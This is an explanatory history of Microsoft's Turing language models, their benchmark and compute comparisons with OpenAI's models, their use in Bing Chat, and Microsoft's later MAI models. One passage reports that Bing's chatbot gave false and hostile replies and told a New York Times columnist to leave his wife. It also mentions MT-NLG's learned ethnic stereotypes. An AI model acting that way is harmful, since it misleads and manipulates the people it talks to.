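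The researchers were not always to blame when their work was slow to reach products. Horvitz recalled a review in about 2008 at which Gates asked the Office team, "What about AI?" Someone replied that AI didn't really work, and Horvitz compared this to Kodak's executives dismissing digital cameras. When a product team or chief executive did want the research, it could reach products quickly. Nadella saw a speech translator soon after he took over in 2014 and promptly approved it for Skype. The Turing models also reached Bing and Office quickly, so the complaint only partly applies to them.

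Microsoft Research also helped make the case for spending on scale. In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft and Mark Sellke of Harvard published "A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry". A model can memorise *n* noisy examples with roughly *n* parameters. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, under fairly general conditions, a model needs about *n* × *d* parameters to fit them smoothly, meaning that a tiny change in the input cannot cause a big jump in the output. Here *d* is the number of values that describe each example. It is large for images and text, so the theorem gave a reason to build much larger models than memorising the data would require.

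According to GeekWire, the paper helped convince Nadella and other leaders to spend billions more on AI infrastructure. Lee called it a "major, major moment". The paper came too late to explain the 2019 investment, but it is evidence that Microsoft Research made a contribution. OpenAI also benefited, because it trained its models on infrastructure that Microsoft built. Bubeck left for OpenAI in October 2024.

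### What became of the Turing team

Saurabh Tiwary, who led the Turing team, also led Microsoft's technical partnership with OpenAI, according to *Saurabh Tiwary*, a biography published by Alphabet's investment fund CapitalG. The biography does not say when he took on the second job. At some point, then, the person best placed to argue for the Turing models was also responsible for making OpenAI's models work at Microsoft. That could have given him a conflict of interest, or a better view than anyone else of how the two families of models compared.

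Tiwary later worked on Microsoft's Copilot assistants and stayed at the company until June 2024, according to The Org's *Saurabh Tiwary*. He then joined Google, where he runs the Cloud AI business. His career suggests that Microsoft moved at least part of the Turing team's expertise into its OpenAI-based products. It is not publicly known how many of his engineers also moved to those products.

The Turing team's own account is mostly missing. Tiwary and Rangan Majumder both spoke publicly about the models' successes before ChatGPT came out. Neither is known to have said publicly whether the team wanted to compete with OpenAI for Microsoft's products, or how it reacted to the decision to rely on OpenAI. The resentment that reporters described came from unnamed employees and from other parts of the company.

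There is also no known order to sideline the Turing models. GeekWire reported none after reviewing the exhibits in the Musk case, and none appears in the published accounts of Nadella's and Scott's testimony. The exhibits are only a partial record, so such an order could still exist. But Microsoft's leaders would hardly have needed one. Once they had given OpenAI the supercomputer, the Turing team had enough compute to keep improving search and Office but would have struggled to train a replacement for GPT-4.

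## How Microsoft's own models compared, in tests and in Bing

When Microsoft began planning a new chatbot for Bing in 2022, it had two large text generators of its own, Turing-NLG and MT-NLG. Turing-NLG was clearly weaker than GPT-3. MT-NLG was slightly better than GPT-3, but by then OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to follow instructions and had a much stronger model on the way.

### Size, training text and compute

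Turing-NLG held its size record for less than four months, until *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues) introduced GPT-3 in May 2020.

Training a model takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to predict the next token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

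Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. MT-NLG, with 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens, took about 8.6 × 10²³, or 2.7 times as many. Microsoft reported training Turing-NLG for 300,000 steps, each on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. That is 157 billion tokens in total, and the training took about a twentieth of GPT-3's compute.

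| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (GPT-3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing-NLG (2020) | 17 billion | 157 billion | 9 | 0.05 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1 |
| MT-NLG (2021) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.9 |

GPT-3 and MT-NLG were trained on similar text. About 60% of GPT-3's mixture was filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and the rest was selected web pages, books and Wikipedia. MT-NLG's engineers combined 15 datasets, including two Common Crawl snapshots and 11 parts of the Pile, an open collection of books, scientific papers, computer code and other text.

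MT-NLG's engineers trained it on Nvidia's Selene supercomputer, which had 4,480 GPUs. At the speed they measured on three-quarters of the machine, the whole run would have taken about five weeks. So Microsoft's largest language model was trained on a partner's computer, while OpenAI used the supercomputer that Microsoft had built. This fits Nadella's testimony that the in-house teams were short of compute, but doesn't prove it. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* names an Azure system as powerful enough for such work, but does not explain why the team used Selene.

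### The published scores

LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, is the only test with scores for all three models. Without worked examples in the prompt, Turing-NLG got 68.0% right, GPT-3 76.2% and MT-NLG 76.6%. With examples, GPT-3 reached 86.4%, and even a version with 2.7 billion parameters beat Turing-NLG's score, though this comparison is a little unfair because Turing-NLG had no examples.

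Turing-NLG scored only 1.5 percentage points higher on LAMBADA than a model half its size, which some researchers took as a sign that making models bigger was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues cited this argument but disagreed, reporting a gain of 8 points for GPT-3.

MT-NLG did better than GPT-3 on all eight tests below. The scores are percentages, and both models saw a few examples first.

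| Test | Task | GPT-3 | MT-NLG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 86.4 | 87.2 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no from a paragraph | 77.5 | 84.8 |
| RACE-h | Answer harder questions from English exams | 46.8 | 47.9 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest next action | 79.3 | 82.4 |
| Winogrande | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| PIQA | Choose the practical way to do a task | 82.3 | 83.2 |
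| ANLI | Judge whether one statement follows from another | 34.0 | 39.6 |
| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same meaning twice | 55.3 | 58.5 |

Most of these gains are small for a model with three times as many parameters as GPT-3. MT-NLG's lead on ANLI is more meaningful than it looks, because GPT-3 did little better than guessing among the three possible answers.

The engineers who built MT-NLG wrote that nobody should deploy it in products as it was. They had trained it without any measures against bias and found that it associated offensive stereotypes with several ethnic groups. They thought later work could fix this, and GPT-3 had similar faults, so the bias was a reason to improve MT-NLG rather than abandon it.

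### Why the extra size bought so little

Five months after Microsoft and Nvidia announced MT-NLG, researchers at Google's DeepMind showed that it was far too big for the amount of text it had learned from. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that a model's prediction error was roughly

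*E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *E* is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Adding parameters reduces only the second term, and adding text reduces only the third. A developer who keeps enlarging the model without adding text therefore gets less and less for the money. The best use of extra compute was to increase both in about equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter.

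Putting *D* = 20*N* into the formula for compute gives 120*N*². For MT-NLG's 8.6 × 10²³ operations, *N* is about 85 billion parameters and *D* is about 1.7 trillion tokens of text. MT-NLG had six times as many parameters and was trained on a sixth as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It used about a third less training compute than MT-NLG, yet scored higher on four of the five tests where their scores are comparable. MT-NLG led by 0.2 points on the fifth, PIQA.

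The Turing team doesn't deserve particular blame for this, because GPT-3 was also too large for its training text, and earlier scaling research by Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into size. The error was still expensive for a company that wanted to put a model into products. At two bytes per parameter, MT-NLG's parameters alone fill about a terabyte, so holding them takes at least 14 of Selene's 80-gigabyte GPUs. A model with 85 billion parameters would fit on three.

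The rule of 20 also minimises error only for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. It ignores the computing power needed to answer users afterwards. Taking that into account favours still smaller models trained on still more text.

### Stanford's comparison

The best outside evidence is *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a Stanford study by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues published in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. It tested 30 models on the same tasks with the same prompts, usually including five worked examples. One was a closed 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, listed as TNLG v2, which is evidently MT-NLG.

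OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an instruction-trained successor to GPT-3, was the most accurate. It won more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons with other models across the 16 main tasks. MT-NLG came second, ahead of the original GPT-3 and every model from Google and Meta in the study. (Google's strongest models were missing because the researchers could not get access to them.)

The two leading models, OpenAI's and MT-NLG, scored almost the same on some tasks. In one, models ranked web passages by how well they answered a search query, with the highest score for putting a useful passage first. OpenAI's model scored 39.8% and MT-NLG 39.7%, and on a harder version of the task MT-NLG was ahead by 0.1 points. They were also close on factual questions that a model had to answer from memory, at 38.9% and 38.5%.

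But OpenAI's model was far ahead on other things that matter in a chatbot. On a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, it scored 62.0%, and no other model passed 37%. It got 35% of school mathematics problems right, second only to OpenAI's code model, and no other model exceeded 16%. MT-NLG's score on questions about stories fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the researchers added disturbances such as typing errors, which search engine users often make.

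On the evidence available in 2022, MT-NLG was one of the best language models in the world. It was good enough for much of what Bing already did, but a much riskier choice for open-ended conversation.

### What instruction tuning added

A model trained only to predict text will continue a prompt in any plausible way. Given a question, it may write more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Instruction tuning trains it to respond to the request instead. The researcher Ahmed Awadallah describes the process in Microsoft's *AI Explainer*. First, people write prompts and good answers to them, and engineers train the model on these. Then the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. Engineers use the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the main model so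 that its answers score higher.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI reported that human judges preferred its instruction-tuned model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The judges also preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

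The Stanford results also suggest that tuning can make up for size. A tuned Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters came third for accuracy, just behind MT-NLG, which was ten times its size. The study probably understates how much tuning helps a chatbot, because it supplied worked examples, which people rarely type before asking a question, and Awadallah notes that tuning helps most when there are none.

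Microsoft could in principle have tuned MT-NLG in the same way, since OpenAI had published the method and Anthropic had used it on a smaller model. No tuned version of MT-NLG is publicly known. OpenAI could also train and test its models on requests that customers sent through its API, an advantage that was harder to copy.

### Inside Bing Chat

Microsoft was testing a chatbot in Bing long before ChatGPT. In February 2023 the company told The Verge that "Sydney" was an old codename for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Microsoft didn't say whose models these were, so the Sydney tests are poor evidence about the Turing models. They do show that Microsoft wanted a search chatbot for at least two years before it had one it was willing to launch widely.

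Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search and AI, wrote that month that OpenAI had shared its next model the previous summer, and he called it "game-changing". OpenAI later released this model as GPT-4. The Bing team therefore had it months before Peter Lee briefed Nadella in December. MT-NLG was slightly better than GPT-3, but when Microsoft chose a model for Bing, the relevant comparison was with GPT-4, which was two generations further on.

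Even GPT-4 was not enough on its own, because it had no information about events after its training. Microsoft built Prometheus to connect it to Bing. Prometheus turned a user's question into one or more search queries, ran them, and passed the results to GPT-4, which wrote a single answer with links to the pages it drew on. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI may not be to blame for Bing chatbot mistakes*, Turing models helped to rank Bing's search results. GPT-4 therefore often wrote its answers from pages that Turing models had helped to select.

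Turing models also wrote some of the answers. Ribas told Wired that Prometheus sent them the questions it classified as simple. The Decoder's *Microsoft seeks Plan B for more cost-effective AI, sidestepping OpenAI's GPT-4* cites Mikhail Parakhin, another head of search at Microsoft, on the three modes users could choose from. Creative and Precise used only GPT-4, while Balanced, probably the most popular, also used Turing models. The Turing models had to recognise the easy questions and pass the hard ones on.

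Cost was the likely reason for the split. A large model performs billions of operations for every token it writes, and Microsoft had to pay for that computation on each Bing query, often without earning anything from the reply. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that ChatGPT cost OpenAI about $700,000 a day to run, and Microsoft was planning to put similar features into products with perhaps a billion users. In 2023 Lee reportedly told his researchers to devote most of their 2,000 GPUs to smaller, cheaper models, even if these were less capable than GPT-4.

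The founder of Silo AI, an AI company, suspected that Turing models usually gave the first reply in a conversation and that this made first replies worse. Ribas denied that first replies were worse in general and blamed vague questions. Neither published figures, so it's impossible to say how much the Turing models hurt Bing Chat's quality, if at all.

Microsoft launched the chatbot on 7 February 2023. It used OpenAI's model, which was the most capable one available to Microsoft but not yet a finished product. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023) cites a later Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned that putting an unfinished version of GPT-4 into a search engine was risky. Within days, users were publishing false and hostile replies from the chatbot. In one long conversation, it called itself Sydney and told a New York Times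 columnist to leave his wife. In response, Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

### Microsoft's return to its own models

In May 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft was training a model called MAI-1, with about 500 billion parameters, under Mustafa Suleyman. MT-NLG was close to that size, but by 2024 developers knew to train on much more text. In Semafor's *Microsoft’s star AI chief peers into OpenAI’s code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (2024), published the following month, the reporter could not confirm that Microsoft was building anything near GPT-4's scale. The reporter thought that doing so would waste tens of billions of dollars when Microsoft could use OpenAI's models anyway, and that the company just wanted to keep its skills fresh.

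By March 2025, an unnamed source had told Bloomberg that a family of MAI models had produced test results competitive with OpenAI's and Anthropic's (Day, 2025, *Microsoft creates in-house AI models it believes rival OpenAI's*). The first public result was more modest. Microsoft trained MAI-1-preview on about 15,000 GPUs and released it that August, and it entered in 13th place on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes between anonymous answers.

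According to Fortune's 2025 interview with Suleyman, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI still barred the company at that point from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the compute it could use to train a model. The new agreement of 28 October 2025 allows Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, although a compute limit still applies if it uses OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone has declared AGI.

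It is unclear when the old restriction began or exactly how high the cap was. If it already applied in 2021, it still allowed Microsoft to help train MT-NLG with more compute than GPT-3 used. So the restriction can't be why MT-NLG was weaker than OpenAI's later models, but it may be part of why Microsoft never trained a much larger successor.

Microsoft caught up quickly after the ban ended. In June 2026 it announced MAI-Thinking-1. According to Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026), people preferred the model to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind tests, and it matched the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 on coding. The coding claim depends on the test. In *Microsoft MAI vs Claude*, Pritchard (2026) found Opus 4.6 ahead on three of four benchmarks, including two that tested programming and computer use, while Microsoft's model led only in competition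 mathematics.

In October Suleyman told staff that a new model, MAI-Base-2, was better than the one underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had needed a quarter of the compute, according to Ehsan's *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (2026) and other journalists' reports. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion per token, according to a Chinese account of the meeting, 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). It therefore does less than a sixth as much arithmetic per token as MT-NLG did.

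Suleyman was more cautious in public. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories all report log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (lower is better). *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its newest models. Suleyman reported 0.819 for Microsoft's model and described this as "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. In October he had called Microsoft's model better, though he may have been using different test text then. Microsoft now has its own model that predicts text much better than GPT-4 did, though not as well as OpenAI's latest.

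Liang and colleagues found in 2022 that prediction scores were a poor guide to accuracy when comparing models from different developers, so the scores don't settle which model is more useful. Microsoft is also competing on price. In November 2026 it announced another group of models under the title *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*. It claims that its programming model, MAI Code 2, achieves 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the cost, although Aleinikov's *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (2026) points to a "cliff" in its results on another test, SWE-Atlas. Microsoft had also used the Turing models to save money in 2023, when it gave them Bing's easy questions instead of paying for a stronger model.
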